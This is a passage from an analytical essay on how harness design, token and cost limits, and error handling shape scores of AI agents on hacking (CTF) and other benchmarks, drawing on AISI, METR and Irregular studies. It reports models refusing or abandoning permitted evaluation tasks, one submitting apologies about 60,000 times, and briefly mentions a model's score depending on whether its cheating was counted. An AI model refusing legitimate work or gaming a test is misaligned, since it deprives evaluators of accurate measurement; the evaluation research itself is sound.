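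A single line in the prompt could provide much of the same improvement as the harness. One skill was an instruction to use the supplied context and return the shortest phrase that answers the question. It added 66.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B at H0 but only 2.2 at H2, where the harness had already fixed the format. Ablating either the skill or the harness from the finished agent could therefore understate its importance.

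The gain on Amazon SOP barely moved under rescoring, from 48.03 points to 46.33. The more lenient parser ignored differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation, and accepted two ways of laying out the answer, but it still required the correct action and values. Surface formatting can't explain the gain, then, but that doesn't mean all of it was better work. Jin and colleagues divided the rise from H1 to H2 according to why each run had failed at H1:

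| Why the run failed at H1 | Share of the gain at H2 |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted before making the required observations | 41.0% |
| The answer didn't fit the schema, for example because it had extra fields | 38.2% |
| The agent gave a tool the wrong values | 9.2% |
| The final values were wrong | 1.9% |
| The formatting differed only on the surface | 2.0% |
| Other or ambiguous | 8.1% |

Premature submissions and wrong values, which together make up 52% of the gain, are clearly failures to do the task. Up to about 40% of the gain could be due to format, mostly schema mismatches. Rescoring can't settle those cases, because at H1 the run stopped at its first invalid action and nobody knows what the agent would have done next. Similarly, if a CTF run ended with a malformed command on turn three, we couldn't tell from the saved run whether the agent would have found the flag on turn eight.

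The SQuAD result is an extreme case for security evaluators because H0 gave the model no answer format, whereas a CTF harness normally explains how to submit the flag. The step from H1 to H2 is closer to a choice a security evaluator might face. The model knows the format at both levels, and the difference is what happens when it gets the format wrong.

A response can also meet the format requirements and contain the correct answer, yet still be scored as wrong. Jin and colleagues optimised one skill for Qwen3.5-9B and then gave it to GPT-5.6-sol unchanged. On Hotpot Context, GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.0 at H1 without the skill and 13.6 with it. The skill made the model fill its answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A correct answer was still present in 74.1% of the responses, almost as many as without the skill. H2 didn't help because the field was present and filled, so the harness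 had no error to report. A schema that accepts any string as a flag would allow the same failure.

### Returning errors to the agent

Some malformed actions led the agent to fail the whole task. On a version of the Hotpot questions that requires searching Wikipedia, one skill led Qwen3.5-9B to repeat malformed actions until it ran out of turns. It scored 3.9 at H1, compared with 25.9 without the skill. At H2, the harness returned an error message for each malformed action, and the score with the skill rose to 28.4. Of the 221 runs that changed from failure to success, 215 did so after one of these messages.

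The quality of the error message may have mattered. At the minimal level, the agent saw only "Tool action failed." after a tool error, while H2 returned the error text, such as a notice that the title didn't exist. But H2 also allowed up to three extra requests for a missing final answer, so the study can't separate the effect of better error messages from that of extra chances to answer. None of the three stronger models fell into this loop.

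Jin and colleagues then checked whether Qwen3.5-9B's failures at H1 showed signs of an error, such as a missing tag or a rejected action. On SQuAD, 76.9% of the failures that showed such signs became successes at H2, compared with 1.3% of those that didn't. The figures were 24.2% and 1.5% on the Wikipedia task, and 21.5% and 17.4% on spreadsheets, a much smaller difference.

An error message helps only if the agent can use it. In the coding tasks, the harness showed Qwen3.5-9B an error in at least 70% of runs, but the model repaired no more than 2% of those errors because the test results didn't indicate what to change. In the spreadsheet tasks, it repaired about two thirds of the errors, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

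An agent that fails to submit a flag it has found doesn't always get an error. Calling a nonexistent tool or typing `submit` into the shell produces one, but printing the flag with `echo` doesn't. If the agent states the flag in a sentence and stops, a harness like Inspect can respond to the missing tool call, but a harness that only returns errors from tools would not detect the failure.

Jin and colleagues also compared remedies on the same 428 failed runs of Qwen3.5-9B, measuring how many succeeded with each remedy. The runs had failed because of an execution error, a mistake about the state of the task or a badly formed answer.

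| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the task again with no changes | 4.3% |
| Double the limits on tokens, turns and time | 5.2% |
| Add a skill | 18.4% |
| Move from H1 to H2 | 33.5% |
| Replace the model with GPT-5.6-sol | 48.2% |

For these failures, returning errors did about two thirds as well as switching to a far stronger model. The harness did worse by comparison on other kinds of failure. When the model didn't know a fact, H2 rescued 0.4% of runs and the stronger model rescued 65.5%.

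### Showing the error or hiding it

A harness can also discard an invalid action and prompt the model again without mentioning the error. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that these silent retries worked better than showing the error, which seems to contradict the gains at H2.

The models had a limited number of queries to solve search puzzles. In one puzzle, the model explored a tree to find the node with the highest hidden value, and could only query nodes next to ones it already knew. Structured output ensured that every query had the right format, but the model could still query a node that wasn't available. The harness then retried without reporting the error, up to 20 times per episode. If the errors continued, it explained the problem and allowed up to five more attempts. Invalid queries didn't count towards the limit.

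JafariRaviz and colleagues report that models shown their error often repeated the same invalid query. They don't give figures, so the size of the difference between error messages and silent retries is unknown. If they judged error messages only on cases where silent retries had already failed, those may also have been the hardest cases. Even so, the observation fits SWE-agent's practice of deleting a malformed reply once the model has recovered.

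The two studies differ most obviously in randomness. JafariRaviz and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 where the model allowed it, so a second request could produce a different query. Jin and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which means the software picks the most likely token each time. At that setting, a silent retry sends the same conversation to the same model and will usually produce the same mistake, while the error message at least changes the text the model is responding to.

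The kind of mistake matters too, and silent retries can work better for occasional slips. Suppose a harness allows three retries and a model produces a valid action 90% of the time. If each silent retry is an independent draw, all four attempts fail 0.01% of the time (0.1^4). If seeing the error makes the model more likely to repeat it, so that each retry succeeds only 60% of the time, the failure rate is 0.64% (0.1 × 0.4^3).

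Silent retries are good for slips but help little when the model has misunderstood the tool. If it writes a valid call only 2% of the time, four attempts with silent retries all fail 92% of the time (0.98^4). An error message that explains the correct form and raises the chance to 50% for the remaining three attempts cuts the failure rate to about 12% (0.98 × 0.5^3).

The tasks in the two studies seem to fit this pattern. In the tree puzzle, the prompt had already stated the rule and the harness listed nodes that the model could query, so an error message would have added little. The Wikipedia agent kept producing malformed actions until its turns ran out, and the SQuAD agent left out the tags in about half its runs. These failures look like misunderstandings or strong habits, so a reminder of the correct format would be useful.

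This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. A direct test would take saved conversations that end in an invalid action, continue each one both ways, at a temperature of 0 and again at 0.7, and count the retries. Silent retries can raise a score while removing every sign of the errors from the conversation, so an evaluator measuring an agent's reliability has to log the discarded outputs.

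A security harness could reasonably use both methods, with one silent retry followed by a specific message. If an agent calls `submit_flag` when the tool is `submit`, the retry might fix it. If it doesn't, the message should give the correct name, because the model would have to guess it if the message were only "invalid action".

### When harnesses have different budgets

A harness comparison can be misleading if one harness gets more turns than another. In Jin and colleagues' budget tests, the lowest setting allowed three turns, 4,096 tokens and two minutes, and the middle one allowed 30 turns, 16,384 tokens and six minutes. On Amazon SOP, the best setting scored 81 points higher than the lowest, because the agent couldn't finish the inspection at the lowest setting. Someone who ran one harness at the low setting and another at the middle setting might credit the second harness with a gain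 that came almost entirely from its budget.

Equal turn limits don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a turn can do more in one harness than in another. In a shell, an agent can use a single script to log in to a server, send a request and save the reply. In an interactive session, it may need a turn for each line. EnIGMA's agent sent an average of 3.7 lines per server connection, each as a separate action.

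This may have affected the terminal version of Cybench's agent. With the usual limit of 15 turns per task, GPT-4o solved four tasks in the terminal and seven in structured bash. In the guided mode, it reached the flag in eight tasks in the terminal and nine in structured bash, which narrowed the gap from three tasks to one. The guided questions give hints, and each question also comes with five turns, so a task with five questions, such as MOTP, allows 25 turns instead of 15. It's therefore unclear from these results whether GPT-4o needed the hints or the extra turns.

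A cost cap has a similar problem when used to compare models. Abramovich and colleagues capped every model at $3 per challenge. If one model costs 10 cents a turn and another costs 20, the first gets 30 turns and the second gets 15. That is reasonable for a buyer with $3 to spend, but an evaluator who wants to know which model is better at hacking would be giving the cheaper one twice as many turns.

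Extra steps inside the harness also use up the agent's budget. In Jin and colleagues' study, the H3 revision roughly doubled token use but raised the score by at least five points in only seven of 96 comparisons. Moving from H1 to H2 typically added almost no tokens and never lowered a score by five points or more. Under a tight token cap, an agent that reviews its work could run out of tokens before submitting a flag that it would have submitted with a simpler harness.

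## Raising turn and token limits: how many failures become successes

Raising an agent's limits tests whether it failed because its budget ran out. Doubling the limits barely helped in Jin and colleagues' tests, but security evaluators have raised them much further, in some cases to 50 million tokens per attempt or more, and seen much larger gains.

An evaluator doesn't need a separate set of runs for each limit. It is enough to run every task under one high limit, record when the agent succeeds, and work out what the score would have been under any lower limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the resulting success curve. For run i, let s_i be 1 if the agent ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let κ_i be the number of tokens it has used by then. Under a limit of t tokens, the run scores

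S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and S_i(t) = 0 otherwise.

The average of S_i(t) over all runs is the success rate at limit t. If this rate is still rising at the highest limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a lower limit. That seems reasonable if the agent can't see its limit, but an agent that knows it has three turns left will probably submit sooner than one that knows it has 300.

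### What a success curve leaves out

The curve records when the agent submits the flag, and ignores when the flag first appears. In these five invented runs, the difference matters:

| Run | Flag appears | Agent submits it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Turn 9 | Turn 10 |
| B | Turn 10 | Turn 11 |
| C | Turn 8 | Turn 40 |
| D | Turn 45 | Turn 46 |
| E | Never | Never |

With a limit of 10 turns, only agent A succeeds. With 12 turns, agent B succeeds too, and with 50 turns, four of the five do. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 therefore adds three successes, but only agent D needed the extra turns to find the flag. In the other two runs, the flag had already appeared by turn 10, but agent B needed one more turn to submit it and agent C overlooked it for 32 turns.

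C and D look the same on the success curve because each adds one step after turn 39. A second curve, counting the runs in which the flag has appeared, would separate them. By turn ten the flag has appeared in three runs and the agent has submitted it in one, so the gap between the curves is two runs out of five. Two extra turns, the increase Palisade made on InterCode-CTF, close half of that gap.

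### Fifty million tokens

AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each reran some of their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, compares models from November 2025 with earlier ones. No model can hold 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI's harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a shorter version, a method called compaction. Irregular did something similar.

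Success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Previously, extra budget had rarely changed results, because agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake.

These late solutions are unlikely to be flags that the agent had already found but lacked the budget to submit. A model with a 200,000-token context window can't use more than that in one call, so a final call to `submit` would use at most 0.5% of the 40 million extra tokens. An agent would have to find a flag in the last 2% of the 10-million-token budget to run out of tokens before it could submit. That could happen once or twice, but it can't plausibly explain 8% of the tasks. An agent might also hold a flag for millions of tokens without recognising it, as agent C did, and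 only the transcripts could rule that out. Still, most of the gain almost certainly came from more searching.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings (log₂(25)), so this model would gain 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4 points would take 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last 5.4 would take about 25 million.

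The cost of a single attempt is modest. An average AISI run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run on its easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the others, and nearly $100 on a few. The total is large because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI acknowledges a weakness in both experiments. The newer models ran with compaction as well as a larger budget, and AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. Comparing several models in the same type of harness does suggest that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. The samples were also too small to estimate the success rate precisely at any particular budget.

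### Cost per success

Raising the limit never reduces the number of solutions found, so an evaluator needs a way to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at a hard challenge, and every failed attempt uses up its whole cap. Eight attempts would succeed at an average cost of $5 each, a ninth would succeed at a cost of $30, and the other 11 would never succeed.

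| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| $10 | 8 | $160 | $20 |
| $50 | 9 | $620 | $69 |

With a $2 budget the agent nearly always stops too early, and with $50 most of the money goes on attempts that would never have succeeded. AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise on their difficult challenges, and suggest setting the budget at the lowest point on the curve.

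That is sensible advice for someone who wants to know what hacking with an agent costs, but it is less suitable for estimating the most a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at $10 would miss the ninth success, which on a benchmark might be the only solution to the hardest task. Unsubmitted flags also distort the measure. If the agent found the flag in four of the 12 failed attempts at $10 but failed to submit it because of a format error, a better parser would cut the cost per success from $20 to about $13 without changing the budget.

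### More tokens and more chances to submit

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, asked whether the effect extends beyond security. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. They also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 CTF tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The security curves are therefore based largely on the same evidence as before and don't independently confirm the earlier findings.

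For the five other benchmarks, they measured how much the score rose from the top of the usual published budget to their own limit:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
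| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because they are measured from the usual limit, and most of the improvement comes before it. AISI's later summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model giving medical advice has no program to run that would reveal a mistake. A hacking agent can usually detect a mistake by running its exploit to see whether it works.

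All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its recent rate of progress was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar.

Experiments on the five main benchmarks also tested whether letting an agent submit more than once helps. Each run allowed up to 999 submissions, but the harness ended it early if three submissions in a row were essentially the same. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was right, while in the other it saw only "Your answer has been saved" and had to decide whether to continue.

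Repeated submission raised scores above those from the first submission alone, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, it was 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and agents got 90% of the benefit within five submissions with feedback but needed 14 without it.

These figures don't cover flags, because McFadyen and colleagues left the security data out of their analysis of submissions. The CTF runs had only one feedback condition, in which the agent learned whether it had succeeded, and the data included only each run's final submission. We therefore can't tell from them how often an agent submitted a flag in the wrong form and then corrected it. I suspect that repeated submission helps less in CTFs than on an exam, since nobody guesses a flag by luck, and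 that it mainly lets agents fix flags with a missing brace or a dropped letter.

An evaluator can also divide a large token budget among several short attempts instead of using it all on one long one. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on the expert questions. The newest models gained least, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one. In a security evaluation, splitting the budget this way also creates ten token limits instead of one, and an agent can reach any of them with a flag it has found but not submitted.

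### Raising the cap from $3 to $5

*Reveree* seems to point the other way. Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges and recorded how each of the 852 failed runs ended. Half ran out of money, 25% gave up, 19% reached the limit on planning rounds, and the remaining 6% hit tool errors or timeouts. If limits were the real obstacle, relaxing them should have rescued many of these runs. Benkraouda and colleagues tried five changes, each on failures of the matching type:

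| Change | Failed runs | Share rescued | Runs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 14% | 4 |
| GPT-5: $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 10% | 3 |
| GPT-5: 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 11% | 1 |
| Codex: told to persist | 47 | 15% | 7 |
| Codex: told to persist and not give up | 41 | 10% | 4 |

They conclude that competence limited the models more than resources did. Their analysis of the runs gives this some support. On the harder challenges, from university competitions, 76% of successful runs recognised the program's central algorithm, compared with 46% of failed ones. Only 19% of failed runs worked out what input the program would accept. Failed runs also repeated commands more often. Many of these agents were stuck well before the money ran out. 85% of successes came within five minutes, while the typical failure on the harder challenges lasted about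 12 minutes.

But an increase from $3 to $5 is too small to contradict AISI's result. It is about three quarters of a doubling, so at the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's illustration, it should add about four points to the score. Opus 4.7's score of 62.4% corresponds to 53 successes in 85 runs, so four more successes would add 4.7 points. GPT-5's three rescues would add 3.5. The two studies used different tasks and AISI's figures were only an example, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, the rescue rates that Benkraouda and colleagues read as a wall are about what steady improvement would produce over so small an increase.

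The extra $2 raised the budget by 67%, but it may also have raised the number of turns by less than that. If the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, the extra money pays for only about 29% more turns. D-CIPHER, the harness in this study, has one model plan while others carry out the steps in separate conversations, so the true increase is probably between 29% and 67%.

Raising all the limits together would also have been a better test than raising one at a time. When GPT-5 got more planning rounds, its remaining failed runs tended to run out of money instead, and when Codex stopped giving up, it ran out of rounds.

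The counts are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the rescue rate is about 6% to 31% for four rescues in 28 runs, and 2% to 44% for one in nine. Benkraouda and colleagues made only one attempt per challenge and didn't report how many failures would have succeeded on an unchanged second try, so some of the rescues may be due to luck. Luck would strengthen their case, but results from a much larger budget might weaken it. A fair test of AISI's finding would compare $3 with something like $75.

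### The model that got furthest and solved least

*Reveree* divides a reverse-engineering task into eight stages. Codex completed 62.1% of the stages on average, the most of the nine models, but had the lowest score, 44.7%. Benkraouda and colleagues read some of its runs and found that it used the tools well and wrote working scripts, but stalled before turning the results into a flag.

This is only weak evidence that Codex loses flags at the last step. Codex completed only slightly more of the stages than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 61.3%. Agents can also skip stages when they find a shortcut, and on the easier picoCTF challenges, failed runs completed slightly more stages than successful ones (69% against 65%). A model that solves more challenges by shortcut will therefore score lower on this measure. The final stage requires a validated flag, and no separate stage records a flag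 that appeared on the screen but was never submitted. Some of Codex's failures may have happened this way, but the stage scores can't identify them.

### Failures that a larger budget can't reach

The way a run ends puts an upper limit on what more money could do. *CTFusion* includes logs of 3,024 attempts at university-level challenges by three older models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cap of about $3 per attempt. Only 158 succeeded. The 2,866 failures ended in three ways:

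| Ending | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the cost limit | 1,296 | 45.22% |
| Suspended | 870 | 30.36% |
| Gave up | 700 | 24.42% |

A suspended attempt is one in which the agent got stuck in its environment, for example because it opened the text editor vi and couldn't get out, or wrote a script that never finished. Raising the cost limit wouldn't free it, but a time limit on each command might. The harness affects how often this happens. With D-CIPHER, 39% of failures were suspensions and 34% reached the cost limit, while with EnIGMA 21% were suspensions and 58% reached the cost limit.

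A higher cost cap could directly help at most the 45% of failures that reached it. The harness ended those attempts immediately, whatever the agent was doing, so they could include agents that had finished the work but not yet submitted the flag, as well as agents that had made no progress.

When successes are rare, rescuing even a small share of failures can raise the score substantially. If a larger cap rescued 10% to 14% of the 1,296 attempts, as it did in *Reveree*, it would add between 130 and 181 successes, roughly doubling the total of 158. These older models would probably benefit less.

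### The strongest models under a low cap

By May 2026, the best models were good enough to solve many CTF tasks within a small token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that AISI can compare new models with old ones. It includes six tasks that AISI estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

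AISI summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long an expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is now useful mainly because it makes the tasks harder.

For models that hadn't reached this level, a larger token budget raised the estimate substantially. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million, according to AISI. For the leading models as a group, it rose from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. The two-hour figure looks too low for a group that includes Mythos Preview. AISI probably took both figures from a trend fitted across models, which Mythos Preview had already outperformed.

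In the same research, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, so low caps hide agents' ability to complete the hardest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's latest test, Zero Energy, needed still more. It is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent's goal was to recover the stored password hash of an administrator account, which serves much the same purpose as a flag. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for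 GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. All 12 runs succeeded, so at least six used 73.1 million tokens or more. A cap of 50 million, which seemed generous in March, would have turned at least half of these successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

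The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start, nobody was defending the network, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't affect the point about budgets.

Scores on single challenges don't reliably predict performance on this kind of task. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack challenges and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. Yet one model solved Zero Energy every time and the other never did, which an evaluator would not have expected from those scores alone.

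### Reporting the limits

AISI asks evaluators to publish the token, turn, cost and time limits they used, so that a reader can tell a weak model from one held back by the limits, but many don't. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for their five main benchmarks and found that 69% didn't report a token budget, 93% didn't report a turn limit, and nearly half didn't report how many submissions the agent could make.

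McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should state what feedback the agent received and compare old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. A single low budget can make progress look slower than it is. When AISI estimated time horizons at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend for the past year's leading models was about 60% steeper.

AISI also recommends publishing the whole success curve, and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve more tasks. For its own CTF suite, that point may be above 50 million tokens, since the latest models scored higher with 100 million or more.

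## What transcripts show about agents that do not submit

Transcripts show whether an agent never found the flag or had it for 30 turns without submitting it, which a success curve can't show. UK AISI reviewed thousands of transcripts from its private hacking tasks. Its study describes in detail how agents with working tools stopped using them, but it doesn't count unsubmitted flags.

### Nine models on 71 tasks

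AISI ran nine models on 71 CTF tasks, from novice to expert level. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, so their scores are out of date. AISI labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 instead of naming them. The letter identifies one of two developers, and higher numbers mean newer models.

Each agent had a Linux machine and five tools: a shell, Python, two programs for reverse-engineering compiled software, and a tool for submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, overflowed its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of flags. If a reply contained no tool call, the harness prompted the model to continue.

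These rules remove several ways for an agent to lose a flag it has found. An agent that writes a submission badly loses only some tokens, and one that states the flag in a sentence gets another turn. AISI also checked the log of tool-call parsing errors and found a negligible number. Even so, the newest model from each developer solved only 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

### Replies without an action

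A model that followed the harness's instructions would make a tool call in nearly every reply. A2, A3 and A4 did so reliably, but B1, B2 and B3 made tool calls in fewer than 75% of their replies. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the study, reports two agents below 50%.

Most messages that lacked a call contained prose rather than a failed attempt at a call. A1 began one message "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and explained at length that it couldn't go on without certain program files. B2 thanked the user and said goodbye. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked the user for information or gave the user instructions. There was no user, and the replies came from a harness that prompted the models to continue.

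A1, B2 and B3 wrote messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. Their messages grew longer during an attempt, and the long ones tended not to include tool calls.

A low tool-call rate could be a result of failure as much as a cause. An attempt ends when it succeeds, while a failed one continues until the tokens run out. If an agent solves one task in 20 replies, all with tool calls, and gets stuck on another for 400 replies, half of them with tool calls, its overall rate is 220 out of 420, or 52%, even though every reply on the solved task included a tool call. AISI doesn't know whether these models would have solved more tasks if they had kept calling tools.

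### Sixty thousand refusals

About 30% of B4's attempts ran to around 800 messages, and in those attempts 95% of its replies were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent this apology through the submit tool, as if it were a flag. In 710 attempts it called that tool about 60,000 times, an average of 85 times per attempt.

One figure caption in the study attributes the heavy use of the submit tool to B1. This is probably a mistake, because the text names B4 whenever it discusses the problem, including in its description of that figure.

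B4 did well on most automatic measures. Its calls parsed and named a tool that existed, and it was the only model from its developer with a tool-call rate close to 100%. Native tool calls had removed the parsing failures, but no parser could detect that B4 wasn't attempting the challenge. A schema that required every submission to start with `flag{` would have blocked the apologies B4 submitted, but it wouldn't have made B4 attempt the challenge.

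An evaluator can infer almost nothing about B4's hacking ability from these zeros. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused, and that B4's true success rate might be much higher.

A4 and B5, the newest models, hardly ever resigned and made fewer improbable guesses at the flag. But about 10% of B5's transcripts still contained a stock refusal, and 31% contained a warning that the request broke the developer's usage policy.

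### METR's judgements about individual failures

AISI described what its agents did but didn't decide which failures an evaluator should excuse. METR did so in 2024, using the distinction between real and spurious failures from its guide to evaluating AI autonomy. The models it tested are now only of historical interest.

According to OpenAI's system card, METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini seemed to struggle with tools in a basic harness, although they wrote sensible plans and good code in a single step. METR then adapted the harness so that these models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The adapted agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, did in the ordinary harness. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining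 failures reflected fundamental limits. But the adapted agent also used other models to act, so its score doesn't measure o1-preview's ability alone.

In METR's report on GPT-4o, annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. The tasks included CTF challenges, software and research. METR classed 78 of the mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and six (4%) as tradeoffs.

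Few of the 152 spurious failures can have been about format. The five most common mistakes, which accounted for 113 of them, were bad reasoning, bad plans, submitting too early, bad code and misreading a result. If format errors had their own category, it was among the remaining 39. METR describes one run that ended because the model filled a tool call with blank space, which better error handling would have fixed. It also describes an agent that sent a shell command to the Python tool, noticed the mistake and carried on, and says that such slips generally did no obvious lasting harm.

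Submitting too early accounted for 18 failures, 12% of the total. In one, the agent wrote a script to search for the word behind a scrambled code, saw no result and submitted "fence" anyway. A prompt that pushes agents to submit could make this mistake more common, even as it recovers flags that other agents find but fail to submit.

METR also tested whether correcting one kind of spurious failure would let the agent succeed. In ten failed runs, the agent had jumped to a conclusion that didn't follow from its reasoning. METR rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74%, and METR didn't report how many would have succeeded on an ordinary second try. If 40% applied to all 78 spurious failures, fixing them would turn 31 runs into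 successes, or a fifth of the 152. The share of failures labelled spurious therefore isn't the share that a better harness would turn into successes.

METR later attributed more of the failures to the tasks. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it traced some seemingly spurious failures to tasks that were ambiguous or depended on tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the faulty tasks hadn't put either model at a disadvantage relative to the other.

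In the same evaluation, METR's harness reminds an agent to submit when it has almost run out of tokens, and for some models the success rate jumps at that point. This is a more direct sign that agents had an acceptable answer and hadn't submitted it. Some may still have been improving their answer, which makes sense for software but not for a flag.

By 2026, the choice of how to score cheating mattered far more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

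### Errors in runs that succeed

An error can appear in most failed runs without causing the failures. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks, none about security. They used GPT-5 to look for several kinds of behaviour in 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. The table gives the share of runs with a tool-use failure.

| Benchmark | What counted as a failure | Failed runs | Successful runs |
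|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Repeating the same failed step without adapting | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Any tool-calling error | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published results) | Not using the tools properly | 89.7% | 83.9% |

The rows define "successful" differently, so they aren't comparable. On SciCode, where "successful" means the agent passed at least one part of a task, every successful run contained an error. An evaluator who read only the failed runs would have found an error in 98% of them and might have blamed the tools.

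The CORE-Bench rates are nearly equal, but the difference in success between runs with and without a tool-use failure is larger. Other figures in the paper imply that about 28% of the CORE-Bench runs succeeded. At that rate, 27% of the runs with a tool-use failure succeeded, compared with 38% of the runs without one. Tool errors might explain this gap, but task difficulty might too, since harder tasks usually take more calls and give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

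Recovering from errors seems to matter more than avoiding them. Agents that corrected a mistake were roughly 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't, depending on the benchmark. This too is only a correlation. A more capable agent will both recover and solve the task more often.

Failure was more closely related to the format of the final answer than to tool errors. On CORE-Bench, the agent's report had the wrong field names or data types in 62.8% of failed runs and 28.1% of successful ones. The second figure is odd, because a report in the wrong format should fail. Perhaps the checker was lenient, or GPT-5 mislabelled some runs.

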